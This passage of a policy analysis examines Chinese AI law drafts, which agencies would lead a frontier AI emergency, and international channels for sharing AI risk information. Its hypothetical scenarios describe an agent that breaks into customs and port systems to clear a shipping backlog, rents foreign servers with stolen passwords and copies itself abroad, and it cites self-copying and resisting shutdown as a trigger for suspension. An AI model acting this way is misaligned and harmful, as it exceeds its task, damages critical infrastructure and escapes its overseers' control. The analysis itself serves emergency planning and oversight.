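Under the Model Law, a company would need a permit before starting research and development on any AI product or service on a *negative list*. The National AI Office would choose what to list according to each product or service's importance and the harm it could do if somebody attacked, altered or misused it. The office would normally have 45 days to decide after accepting an application, and could take ten more.

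The office could suspend a permit after a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties. It could revoke the permit if the company failed to correct the problem in time or had another incident.

Article 54 would cover companies with and without permits. If officials discovered a significant risk in a company's research, even before any incident, they could call in its managers and order them to remove the danger, explain themselves or pay for an outside audit. The company could continue its work if it promised to fix the problem by a deadline and could effectively prevent harm. If officials still thought the work might cause harm, they could order the company to suspend it.

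The Scholars' Draft would also give departments several narrower powers. They could seize equipment used for illegal AI activities (Article 65) or suspend a company's business after a serious violation (Article 82). If significant risks arose in a data centre's operation, a provincial or national department could put another operator in charge (Article 16). But it would be hard to stop a company that had obeyed every rule and still built a dangerous model. The government's emergency plan might include a power to suspend such a model, though the company could question whether a plan gives the government enough authority to do so.

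Both drafts set similar fines and also allow fines of up to 1 million yuan for the managers responsible. The Model Law's general penalties cover violations of Articles 34 to 51, which leaves out Article 33, the requirement for security testing before release. This may be a drafting mistake. The article on working without a permit also appears to contain a mistake, since it cites a provision about answering the public's questions.

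Both drafts give companies some reason to be open with officials. When setting a fine under the Model Law, the office would consider whether the company had notified it as the law requires. Under Article 93 of the Scholars' Draft, a company with an effective compliance system could get a lighter penalty or none if it cooperated and corrected the violation.

### A hacking ability discovered during training

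Suppose a company in Hangzhou is halfway through training a large model when its testers find that the model can break into a simulated hospital network without help. The model has not escaped or attacked anyone. The company plans to finish training in two months and then sell access.

If the Model Law's negative list included models of this kind, the company would already have a permit and an emergency response mechanism, and it would have to evaluate the model's safety during development. Article 29 also requires a new application when technical improvements change the risk. A new ability to break into hospital computer systems would probably qualify. The National AI Office would then learn of the ability before release and could refuse the new permit.

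If the list left such models out, the company's duties would be mostly internal. It would have to identify the risk and take reasonable measures to reduce it (Article 38), but it would not clearly have to tell anyone. The duty to report incidents falls on the provider and applies only once an incident has occurred. Ordinary registration would come too late, because it is due within ten working days after a service starts. Article 52 requires a security review of research that may affect national security, but it leaves the procedure to other regulations. If a whistleblower told the office about the risk, officials could use Article 54 to suspend training.

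Article 95 of Zhang Linghan and colleagues' draft exempts "AI scientific research activities" without defining them. A company training a model it intends to sell is probably developing a product, which the law would cover, but a university training the same model to study it might be exempt, even though the model could do just as much damage if someone stole it.

Article 77 would give the Hangzhou company its clearest duty before release. It applies to *general AI*, which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. CSET's translators note that the Chinese term can also mean artificial general intelligence, but the draft's definition seems broad enough to cover today's leading models. Developers must use value alignment (training a model to act in line with human values) and other technical means to make the model safe. They must also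 assess it regularly, taking its capabilities into account, and report the results to the government. The company's next report should therefore include the hacking ability, though "regularly" could mean once a year.

The other duties in the Scholars' Draft are poorly suited to this case. The company would need a security risk assessment before selling access, but it could keep the results in its own files. The model might not count as critical AI, because the threshold for foundation models depends on how widely they are used as well as their size and computing power. Even if it did count, Article 55 requires developers to disclose security risks to users, and this model has no users yet. Telling future users about its hacking capabilities could also attract customers who want to misuse them.

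Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the entire law, including Article 77. A company planning to release its model as free and open source could therefore argue that it had nothing to report, although officials might reply that an unpublished model is not open source yet. Many of China's most capable models have open weights, so this exemption could exclude some of the models that emergency planners would most want to know about. Under Article 90, a company that provides an open-source foundation model would not share liability for illegal uses of it, even if it knew about them and did nothing.

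Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no such exemption and applies to research and development throughout. Zhou and colleagues added incentives for open source in version 3.0, which may have made the rules more lenient.

If an unreleased AI model escaped and broke into a real hospital's computer systems, the Scholars' Draft would be more useful than the Model Law. Article 43 of the Scholars' Draft requires developers to report a major incident, while the Model Law relies on a provider to report it. An unreleased model has no provider, so its developer might have nobody to notify. A future law could easily fix this by combining the Model Law's early permits with the Scholars' Draft's reporting duty for developers.

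### The *Science* article on open models

Scholars from both groups have since supported more caution about the most capable open models. In 2025 Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan published an article in *Science* with other legal experts and people from industry, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, they believe that Chinese rules help innovation by focusing on companies that provide AI services and by exempting scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. But they recognise "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier ones.

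They want Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing that their frontier systems are safe, and call for international cooperation on extreme risks. They also propose simplifying China's existing rules and making them more consistent, possibly through a single AI law.

The call for caution is hard to reconcile with the blanket exemption in the Scholars' Draft. A simple compromise would exempt ordinary open-source projects but not models above a capability threshold. A student who publishes a small translation model would still be exempt, but the Hangzhou company would have to report its test result. The summary of the *Science* article includes no threshold, so it is unclear whether the signatories would accept this one. Still, it is encouraging that people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both publish open models, supported the general idea.

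### Zhou Hui's proposed power of suspension

In a journal essay in late 2025, Zhou went further than his group's 2023 draft, arguing that the State Council should have explicit legal authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. AI Safety in China reports that he called this a "safety valve" and cited warnings from leading AI scientists that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wanted China to pass a comprehensive AI law first and add this power later.

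The Model Law's power to suspend risky activities would let officials stop one developer after they had found a danger in its work. Zhou's safety valve would let the State Council, China's cabinet, stop every company in the country from developing a technology. No company would then lose ground to domestic rivals by pausing alone, and the decision would rest with a body that can give orders to all the ministries involved.

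Officials could do a lot of damage by misusing this power, for example by suspending a technology to protect a state-owned company from a private competitor, or to stop a model that gives politically embarrassing answers. Zhou's main safeguard is strict criteria for triggering the power. Suspensions would also be temporary and limited to specific technologies.

The criteria would be difficult to write, because the State Council would probably act too late if it needed proof that a model threatened human survival, but requiring only a general suspicion would do little to prevent abuse. A reasonable trigger might be a result that independent testers had repeated, such as a model copying itself to outside servers and resisting shutdown. The law could also make the suspension expire unless officials presented new evidence.

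A domestic suspension would not stop foreign developers. It would also work best before a model's release, when the State Council would depend on developers to report what they had found.

### The case against a comprehensive law

By 2024, support for faster AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view in China, according to the editors' introduction to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a journal symposium with contributors from both drafting groups. But the editors also described major disputes over the law's aims, structure and specific rules. Zhou acknowledged in his essay that legal experts had no consensus on whether China needed a comprehensive law now.

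Legislators have been cautious. Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the national legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, told a forum in 2025 that he saw no urgent need for a comprehensive AI law. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reports that he was also reluctant to draw on the European Union's approach, which sets stricter rules for riskier kinds of AI.

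Another objection is that one law would treat very different systems alike. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, criticises calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation as a product of "risk anxiety" (風險焦慮) and argues that they ignore differences in systems' stage of development, abilities and use. The same rules could easily be too strict for a loan-scoring program and too weak for a possible superintelligence. The essay accepts that China will draft a law and argues about how to design it.

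Regulators can also move faster without a single comprehensive law. Zhang Linghan (2026), who led the Scholars' Draft, praises China's pattern of rapid, targeted rules for concrete problems, starting with recommendation algorithms, in *Progressive AI regulation*. One of the best-known supporters of a comprehensive law thus also sees value in the present approach, though her article does not mean that she has given up on such a law.

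Supporters of a law reply that the present rules are a patchwork. Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that they leave some areas unregulated and regulate others twice. She wants a dedicated law that builds public trust, though she recognises the criticism that strict European rules make it harder for small companies to innovate. Zhou Hui adds that the current system is poorly implemented and coordinated, with unclear authority, and he rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later.

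Targeted rules work well when a problem is visible and the damage is reversible. Regulators could observe the problems recommendation algorithms caused, then write a rule and ask companies to change their apps. They may not get that chance with a model that can shut down hospitals, which is a good argument for legislating early on emergencies. A shorter law on frontier models could do this without also settling copyright, employment and self-driving cars.

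### Where legislation stands

Wang and colleagues report that the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The legislature's 2024 plan referred more loosely to projects on the "healthy development" of AI, and its later plans were also vague. In October 2025, the legislature added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law.

Interest in a wider law then picked up. That same month, the Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the next five-year plan that called for better AI laws and regulations, according to *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026). In December 2025, Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, argued for AI legislation in the Party's official legal newspaper. MLex (2025) says his argument reopened the debate.

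Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports. The planning commission went further in November, in the latest official statement, when it promised to speed up the legislation itself.

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published its own draft. According to Chambers, the search for a unified law is continuing alongside work on rules for particular sectors, so a narrower regulation could impose new duties on AI developers before a unified law does.

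## Which agencies would lead the response

As of early December 2026, China does not appear to have named a lead agency for a frontier AI emergency. A law or a special emergency plan could name one, but neither exists for AI.

Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, called for regular consultation on risks, joint supervision by several departments and emergency drills in the People's Daily essay *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), published on 1 December. He also wanted each duty assigned to a specific post. His proposals suggest that ministries still lacked these basic arrangements, although a regional academic might not know about confidential ones.

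The CAC coordinates the response to ordinary cyberattacks under the 2017 plan. It would probably also be the first to handle an intrusion by an AI agent, but within hours several other agencies would have grounds to lead the response.

### Seven candidates

The legal bases in this table come from published laws and rules. The blind spots are judgements.

| Agency | Legal basis | What it could do | Blind spot |
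|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Cybersecurity Law, 2017 cybersecurity plan, Interim Measures | Take reports, coordinate other departments, call in company managers | Its AI work concentrates on public services and their output |
| MIIT | Telecommunications Regulations, its own plan for public networks, 2021 vulnerability rules | Direct telecoms operators and the data centre companies it licenses | It can see traffic but not a developer's internal tests, and it also promotes the AI industry |
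| Ministry of Public Security | Criminal Law, Cybersecurity Law | Inspect companies, seize servers, question staff | A criminal case needs a culprit, and an agent may have acted without one |
| Ministry of State Security | Counter-Espionage Law, National Intelligence Law | Look for foreign involvement, and order a service to suspend in urgent espionage cases | Accidents with no foreign enemy behind them |
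| Ministry of Emergency Management | Emergency Response Law | Lend rescue teams, supplies and experience of large disasters | No control over networks |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Science and Technology Progress Law, research ethics rules | Find experts, tighten ethics review, withhold research funding | No power over a commercial service that is already running |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Its State Council mandate for economic planning | Bring ministries together, help find spare electricity and computing power | Its usual tools are plans and approvals, which take months |

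The police have unusually direct access to AI companies. Under the ministry's Order 176, they inspect whether network operators meet their security duties, and in 2026 local police inspected AI models and services already on the official register. 每经网's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports that the police found most operators still put their protective resources into making the model "say fewer wrong things" (让模型少说错话) and had no verifiable control over how people used its output or where data went.

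This is some of the best evidence that Chinese companies have prepared mainly for content incidents, and it comes from an enforcement agency. The ministry's cybersecurity bureau also said that registration is an entry procedure and does not prove that a model is secure. The bureau was addressing companies, but the remark also reflects poorly on the CAC, which runs the main filing system. The bureau warned that a company's own rules may count as evidence of poor management if it cannot show that it has followed them. An unrehearsed emergency plan could presumably count against a company in the same way.

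However, the police were inspecting registered models and services, so the inspections probably leave out models still in testing and agents that a company uses only internally.

### The Party commissions and a temporary command

Chinese ministries have roughly equal rank, so one cannot simply give orders to another. Two Party commissions, both chaired by Xi Jinping, can settle disputes between ministries. One of them, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, sets policy on the internet and network security. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is that commission's office under another name, which gives it more influence over ministries than an ordinary regulator would have.

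The Central National Security Commission makes decisions on national security and coordinates the agencies that carry them out, but it publishes very little about how it works. The Ministry of State Security reports to the Party's top political-legal body (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). If that ministry and the CAC disagreed about an AI incident, they might have to take the dispute almost to the top of the Party.

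Two published texts each provide for a temporary command. Under the Emergency Response Law, the State Council, led by the premier, decides how to respond to an extraordinarily serious emergency. It can create a national command body and send working groups to the scene. The 2017 cybersecurity plan provides for its own national headquarters, under the cyberspace commission, and places a permanent emergency office in the cybersecurity coordination bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Neither text specifies which command would take charge if an AI agent broke into a network and the damage spread to ports or hospitals.

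The Covid-19 response is the most useful precedent for a command across ministries. In January 2020 the State Council set up a joint mechanism of 32 departments, led by the health commission, and the Party leadership added a group under Premier Li Keqiang. These bodies were formed about three weeks after officials in Wuhan first announced a cluster of pneumonia cases, whereas an AI agent could do most of its damage in the first day.

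### An intrusion hour by hour

Suppose a freight company in Suzhou builds an agent on a Chinese open-weight model and tells it to clear a backlog of delayed shipments. The agent runs on rented servers in Guizhou. When a customs broker's system denies it access, the agent exploits a known flaw to get in, then breaks into other companies' systems the same way.

| Hour | What happens | Who acts | Text or inference? |
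|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the broker's server and changes some bookings | Nobody, because nobody notices | Inference |
| 2 | A port operator in Malaysia finds an intruder using Chinese addresses | Malaysia's response team contacts CNCERT | Inference from how response teams usually work |
| 3 | The agent reaches a container terminal in Ningbo, and the cranes stop | The terminal must tell its sector's regulator and the police within an hour | Text: 2025 reporting measures, if the terminal is critical infrastructure and the incident is at least "relatively major" |
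| 4 | Several agencies now know | The CAC's emergency office starts coordinating them | Text: 2017 plan |
| 5 | CNCERT traces the traffic to Guizhou | MIIT has telecoms operators block the addresses | Text: MIIT's 2017 measures on network threats |
| 6 | The freight company learns what its agent has done | It switches the agent off, or the cloud company suspends its account | Inference, though the May 2026 guidelines call for developers to be able to block an agent |
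| 7 | Copies of the agent turn up on servers in Singapore and Frankfurt, which it rented with stolen passwords | CNCERT and the police ask their foreign contacts for help | Inference |
| 9 | The terminal has stood idle for six hours | The CAC proposes a national headquarters | The 2017 plan allows one for the worst incidents, but the six-hour test comes from a 2023 draft |
| 12 | Rumours spread that a foreign navy has attacked the port | Officials issue a public statement | Text: the Emergency Response Law requires prompt information, but the choice of speaker is inference |
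| 24 | Malaysia and Germany ask whether China launched the attack deliberately | The Foreign Ministry replies | Inference |

In this example, a foreign company gives China its first warning. The customs broker is the first Chinese victim, but its loss is probably too small for compulsory reporting. The model's developer might be among the last to hear, because it doesn't run the agent and cannot recall the model. The developer's engineers could still help, since they may know how the model behaves when something blocks it.

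At hour five, at least three authorities could order the servers shut down. The police could seize them as evidence of a crime. The government in charge of the response could close the site if there had been an accident. The Ministry of State Security could intervene if it suspected espionage and considered the case urgent. Officials would not yet know whether they were dealing with a crime, an accident or espionage. In practice, someone would probably telephone the cloud company, which could suspend the account without a formal order.

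A fast response could also hamper the investigation. If the company turns off a server immediately, it may erase the agent's working memory before the police have copied it, but if it waits, the agent may reach another port. The published texts do not clearly assign this decision to one official.

Cutting off the network would be a much bigger step. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on communications in a specific area during a major social safety incident, but only if the State Council decides on or approves them. The national emergency plan classifies cybersecurity incidents as accidents, so officials would have to argue that the agent had also caused a social safety incident. Even then, they might hesitate because the restrictions could also cut off hospitals and banks.

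Control over computing power is similarly divided. Cloud companies operate the machines, MIIT licenses the data centre business, and the planning commission influences where new capacity goes. None of them has much power over the model copies in Singapore and Frankfurt.

The CAC would have an awkward role in public communication because it would need to tell companies about the agent quickly, but it also polices online rumours. A moderator might mistake a warning posted by the customs broker three hours into the incident for a rumour.

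CNCERT could send technical details to its partner teams abroad, but it could not credibly tell Malaysia or Germany what the Chinese government had intended. Diplomats such as Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, would need to do that. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that the Chinese and American leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which might provide a channel if an American company was among the victims.

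### Competition and shared work

The most prominent sign that another agency wants a role is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026. Chen listed six risks. The first was to political security and the second was cyberattack; the others were spying and data leaks, foreign technological monopolies, disruption of social governance, and warfare. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities but, as Martin notes, did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

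Most of the culprits in the article are hostile forces, foreign spies or foreign governments, and none of its six risks is a Chinese model escaping its developer's control. Chen also warned that outsiders could take over OpenClaw's permissions on a user's device (text reproduced in 金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, 2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent that spread through China early in the year.

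China Daily reports that Chen wanted stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. The newspaper does not say who would run the platform. Two obvious candidates would be his ministry, which already collects intelligence on foreign models, and the CAC, which has CNCERT.

The article is good evidence that the Ministry of State Security would expect a place in any AI emergency command, and would probably want to lead if it suspected a foreign attack. It is weaker evidence of a contest with the CAC, because Chen chose to publish it in the CAC's own magazine. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that he had also written there a year earlier. *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* (Liu) describes an earlier article of his there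 that already covered AI.

The ministry has also addressed AI outside this magazine. Its social media account warned the public about poisoned training data in 2025, as Lan reported in *AI: from technology myth to security alarm* (2025). In April 2026, Chen wrote about military AI in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

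Chen concentrated on enemies, whereas the September commentary in the CAC's magazine, *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), dealt with accidents at AI companies. It cited the July intrusion into Hugging Face and OpenAI's decision in August to slow some work on its Astra model, which might have reached a "critical" safety threshold. It also quoted an instruction from Xi, given around the start of 2026, to prepare for new risks such as "technological loss of control" (技术失控). Having different agencies handle attacks and accidents could make sense, but officials would have to know which kind of incident they were facing.

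The CAC also has its own list of five kinds of AI security risk, which Wang Lihong presented at a press conference on 1 September, as reported in 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). She is a deputy head of the cybersecurity coordination bureau. Under the 2017 plan, that bureau contains the emergency office, so it would probably handle the first hours of the freight company's incident.

The overlap between agencies is clearer in standards. MIIT set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance. In January 2025, TC260, which works under the CAC, released a draft map of 24 current and future AI safety standards, and MIIT's committee published a detailed plan in March. Concordia AI found that both documents cover agent safety, so a company could receive two sets of advice on how to contain the same agent.

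Agencies tend to act jointly on broader policy. In January 2026, eight departments, including MIIT, the CAC and the planning commission, issued a plan for AI in industry, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026). That July, the planning commission and other departments issued an international cooperation plan that covers computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Joint plans help prevent ministries from contradicting each other, but in an emergency each ministry could assume that another was dealing with the problem.

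### Build on the CAC, create a new office or set up a command?

Building on the CAC would be quickest because it already has a 2017 emergency plan, a hotline, CNCERT's contacts with network operators, and a Party commission above it. The CAC could write an AI annex to the plan and rehearse it within months.

The main drawback of having the CAC lead is that it might continue to treat AI mostly as a source of bad content. The police inspections suggest that such content is what companies have learned to prevent. The CAC would also be poorly placed to lead the response to a pathogen made with a model's help. Foreign governments may be reluctant to give sensitive information to the agency that runs China's internet censorship.

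A new AI office, like the one proposed in the Model AI Law, could hire people who know how to test a model and read its training logs. Developers would have one place to report a model's escape, whether it happened before or after release. However, the office would need years to recruit staff and build contacts, and existing ministries would have to give up some of their powers. If an emergency came in its first year, the office would still depend on the CAC, MIIT and the police for almost everything.

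Some evidence also suggests that the leadership prefers to avoid this kind of choice. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA's network structure spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. The association represents China abroad and advises the government, but in mid-2025 it showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. Singer and colleagues think it could eventually lead to more capacity inside the government for monitoring catastrophic risks, but that capacity would still fall far short of an office that can order a shutdown.

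A cross-ministry command under the State Council would have the broadest authority. It could direct the police, hospitals, telecoms operators and diplomats at once, so it would suit a biological attack as well as a cyberattack. But it would have no permanent staff monitoring AI, so someone else would have to recognise the emergency and ask for the command to be set up. Leaders may also hesitate to create such a body over an incident that has done little visible damage so far.

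It would probably be best to split the lead between the CAC and a State Council command. The CAC would take the first call and run the first few hours, because it can start immediately. The command would then take over under conditions set in a written plan, for example if a model had copied itself abroad or had helped someone obtain a weapon. Its members would need to practise together beforehand. The plan should also name one official who can order the servers shut down before anyone knows whether the cause is a crime, an accident or a foreign attack.

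## China's official proposals for sharing AI risk information between countries

To stop copies of an escaped AI agent on foreign servers, a Chinese emergency command would have to persuade foreign officials to act on a warning from Beijing, and in other cases Beijing would have to act on a foreign warning. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called on countries to give development and security equal weight and to build consensus on AI's risks through dialogue. China (2025) resubmitted the initiative to a UN commission on science and technology.

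### The 2025 Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang presented a longer text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in Shanghai in July 2025. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a thirteen-point road map that covers safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The plan is not binding, and it treats AI as "an international public good", as translated in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

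One clause in the plan's passage on safety calls for countries to promote the sharing of information about AI threats and the development of emergency response. The same passage recommends graded management of AI and a system for testing its risks, so the plan recommends to other countries much of what TC260's framework recommends within China.

The clause leaves out nearly everything an official would need to act on it. The table compares it with China's existing domestic rules for network operators reporting serious cybersecurity incidents.

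| Detail | Domestic reporting rules | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What to share | The systems affected, the harm, the measures taken, and the type and grade of incident | Information on threats, with no definition |
| With whom | Usually the local CAC office | Not stated |
| How fast | Usually within four hours | Not stated |
| Through which channel | A hotline, email or WeChat, among others | Not stated |

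The Action Plan's clause on threat information does not specify whether a test result counts, which Chinese office to contact, or whether that office would keep the details confidential. Confidentiality matters when a warning describes a weakness that other models could exploit. British government testers would have faced these gaps if they had wanted to warn China under the Action Plan after Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around their restrictions in August 2026.

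Some vagueness is normal in a document meant to win the agreement of many governments, and the details could come later. China's proposal to the ITU for guidelines on managing security incidents in generative AI might at least give countries shared terms for describing them. Countries would still need someone responsible for receiving and responding to each other's reports.

### CnAISDA

CnAISDA, the Chinese body that most resembles Britain's AI safety institute, made its public debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its origins go back to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Singer and colleagues write that over the next year, several Chinese groups seemed to be competing to become China's counterpart to these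 institutes. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute that did not yet exist.

CnAISDA settled the competition between institutions by making many of them members. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the MIIT institute that tested open-source coding models. The China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT body, is a more surprising member because it has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or advocate for industrial development among members who mostly study safety.

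The association's relationship with the government is unclear. Its leaders have credibly claimed official support, and several of its experts have access to senior officials. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised the scientific work of Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who helps convene the dialogues that produced several joint statements on AI risk. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, does not appear on the association's website but wrote a newspaper article about its launch. These people can probably get a message to a minister but cannot commit the government to replying.

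In mid-2025, some of CnAISDA's members tested models, but CnAISDA itself did not. The members' tests ranged from checking for answers that embarrass China to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of some of these tests hard to judge.

British testers trying to alert CnAISDA would find a phone number and an address, both at Tsinghua. If they reached the right person, he or she would know which member could repeat the test, which could save days. But CnAISDA has no known power to make Moonshot hand over its logs or restrict the model. It would have to pass the warning to MIIT or the CAC, and the British government could not be sure that it had notified the Chinese government.

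Sending an alert would be harder. Chinese developers have no known duty to tell CnAISDA about a dangerous test result, so it might learn of a model's escape from the news. Even if a member laboratory told it, secrecy and data export laws could limit what it passed on. For an ordinary network intrusion, CNCERT is the better channel because it already has partner teams in dozens of countries that expect such messages. CnAISDA would be more useful for questions CNCERT cannot answer, such as why a model behaved as it did or whether other models share the weakness.

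CnAISDA's foreign counterparts are also changing. The American institute has been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Singer and colleagues considered its future uncertain. France and India launched institutes in January 2025 without mentioning the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. CnAISDA kept the earlier focus on catastrophic risks, which makes it a more natural partner for the British testers than some of the newer institutes are.

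### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) alongside the Action Plan but gave few details of how it would work. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 the government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

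On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more countries, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later.

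On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it still needed two more. According to Yicai, Guo said that China was still working to get the organisation running and that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

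Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the founding agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. Three concern the spread of AI and fair access to it, and the fourth is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Article 3 then lists what the organisation will do:

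- run a platform that matches what some members need with what others can supply;
- help members build their own AI capacity;
- coordinate strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share best practices;
- support joint science and open-source development;
- promote global governance of AI in line with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

There is no function for reporting incidents or responding to emergencies. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an account from a communications body to which six of the signatories belong, lists fewer main functions: technical standards, interoperability and open source. Under "best practices", a member might explain how it had contained an agent months earlier. That could be valuable, but it would not help during an emergency, such as a port's cranes suddenly stopping.

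Article 3 also restricts WAICO to civilian AI. In the first hours of an intrusion, the victim may not know whether the agent came from a company or an army. A member that wanted to avoid questions could say the matter was military and therefore outside WAICO's remit.

WAICO could take on an emergency role without a new treaty. Its decision-making body, the Council, can set up subsidiary bodies, which could include a small office to receive and forward alerts. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, and its quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 votes could create the office, so no single country could block it. If only three had ratified, two could decide for everyone. Magliveras warns that this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement in its early days.

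Company funding might make such an office less independent. WAICO can accept contributions from companies if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work. A developer that helped fund WAICO would not want an alert issued about its own model, and the Council would have to decide whether the funding created a conflict of interest.

The larger limitation is that the United States has not joined WAICO, so an alert office at WAICO would not connect China with the government that oversees OpenAI and Anthropic. Magliveras expects that several states will never want to join, such as those in the European Union that already have binding AI rules. The office would still reach many countries that use Chinese open-weight models, and they have good reason to want warnings. For example, a health ministry in Kenya that ran its appointment system on one of these models would depend on others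 to tell it if the model turned out to have a backdoor.

### Talks with the United States

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first dialogue on AI, which produced no joint statement. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation when he met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025, and the two leaders agreed in May 2026 to start another intergovernmental dialogue. None of these meetings is known to have created a channel for reporting AI incidents.

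A few days before talks with China in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. He met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that officials discussed a communication channel for concerns about AI. Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, quotes Bessent as saying the two sides had picked up where they "left off in Beijing".

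According to Caixin, which has the most specific account, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other about AI safety (AI安全通报机制), which their leaders would consider at their coming summit. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, added that American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI talks.

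China's commerce ministry was much vaguer. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", and that China would stay in close contact about follow-up work. It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva. His remarks, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), covered several subjects of the wider talks, including tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, but did not mention a notification mechanism.

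This is weak evidence that China disliked the idea, because a spokesman would have been unwise to announce something that the leaders had yet to consider. Still, the most concrete public proposal for an alert channel between the two countries came from the United States, although China had been calling for countries to share threat information for over a year.

One advantage of a channel attached to trade talks is that the negotiators can reach both presidents quickly. He Lifeng could assure Washington that nobody in the Chinese government had sent an escaped AI agent, which CNCERT could not credibly do.

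One drawback of the arrangement is that finance and commerce officials do not trace agents or read training logs, so they would need a second line between technical teams, agreed in advance. Another is that if one side walked out of the trade talks over tariffs, its officials might not take a call about an escaped model. The two governments could avoid this problem by agreeing to keep the alert line open whatever happens to the talks.

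The two governments would also have to agree on what to report. Neither is likely to warn the other about every model that is good at hacking, since it may want to use that ability. They might agree on a narrower list, covering agents that are out of control on other people's networks and models that copy themselves abroad. In both cases, the other country may find out anyway, and an early explanation reduces the chance that it mistakes an accident for an attack.

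### The calls for a slowdown

In the same month, Beijing rejected American technology executives' calls to slow frontier AI development, according to the headline of Rao's report. The foreign ministry cited version 3.0 of TC260's framework in reply, implying that China manages the risks as development continues. In the headline of a commentary, Caixin's weekly magazine similarly argued that holding to a safety bottom line is better than calling for a slowdown.

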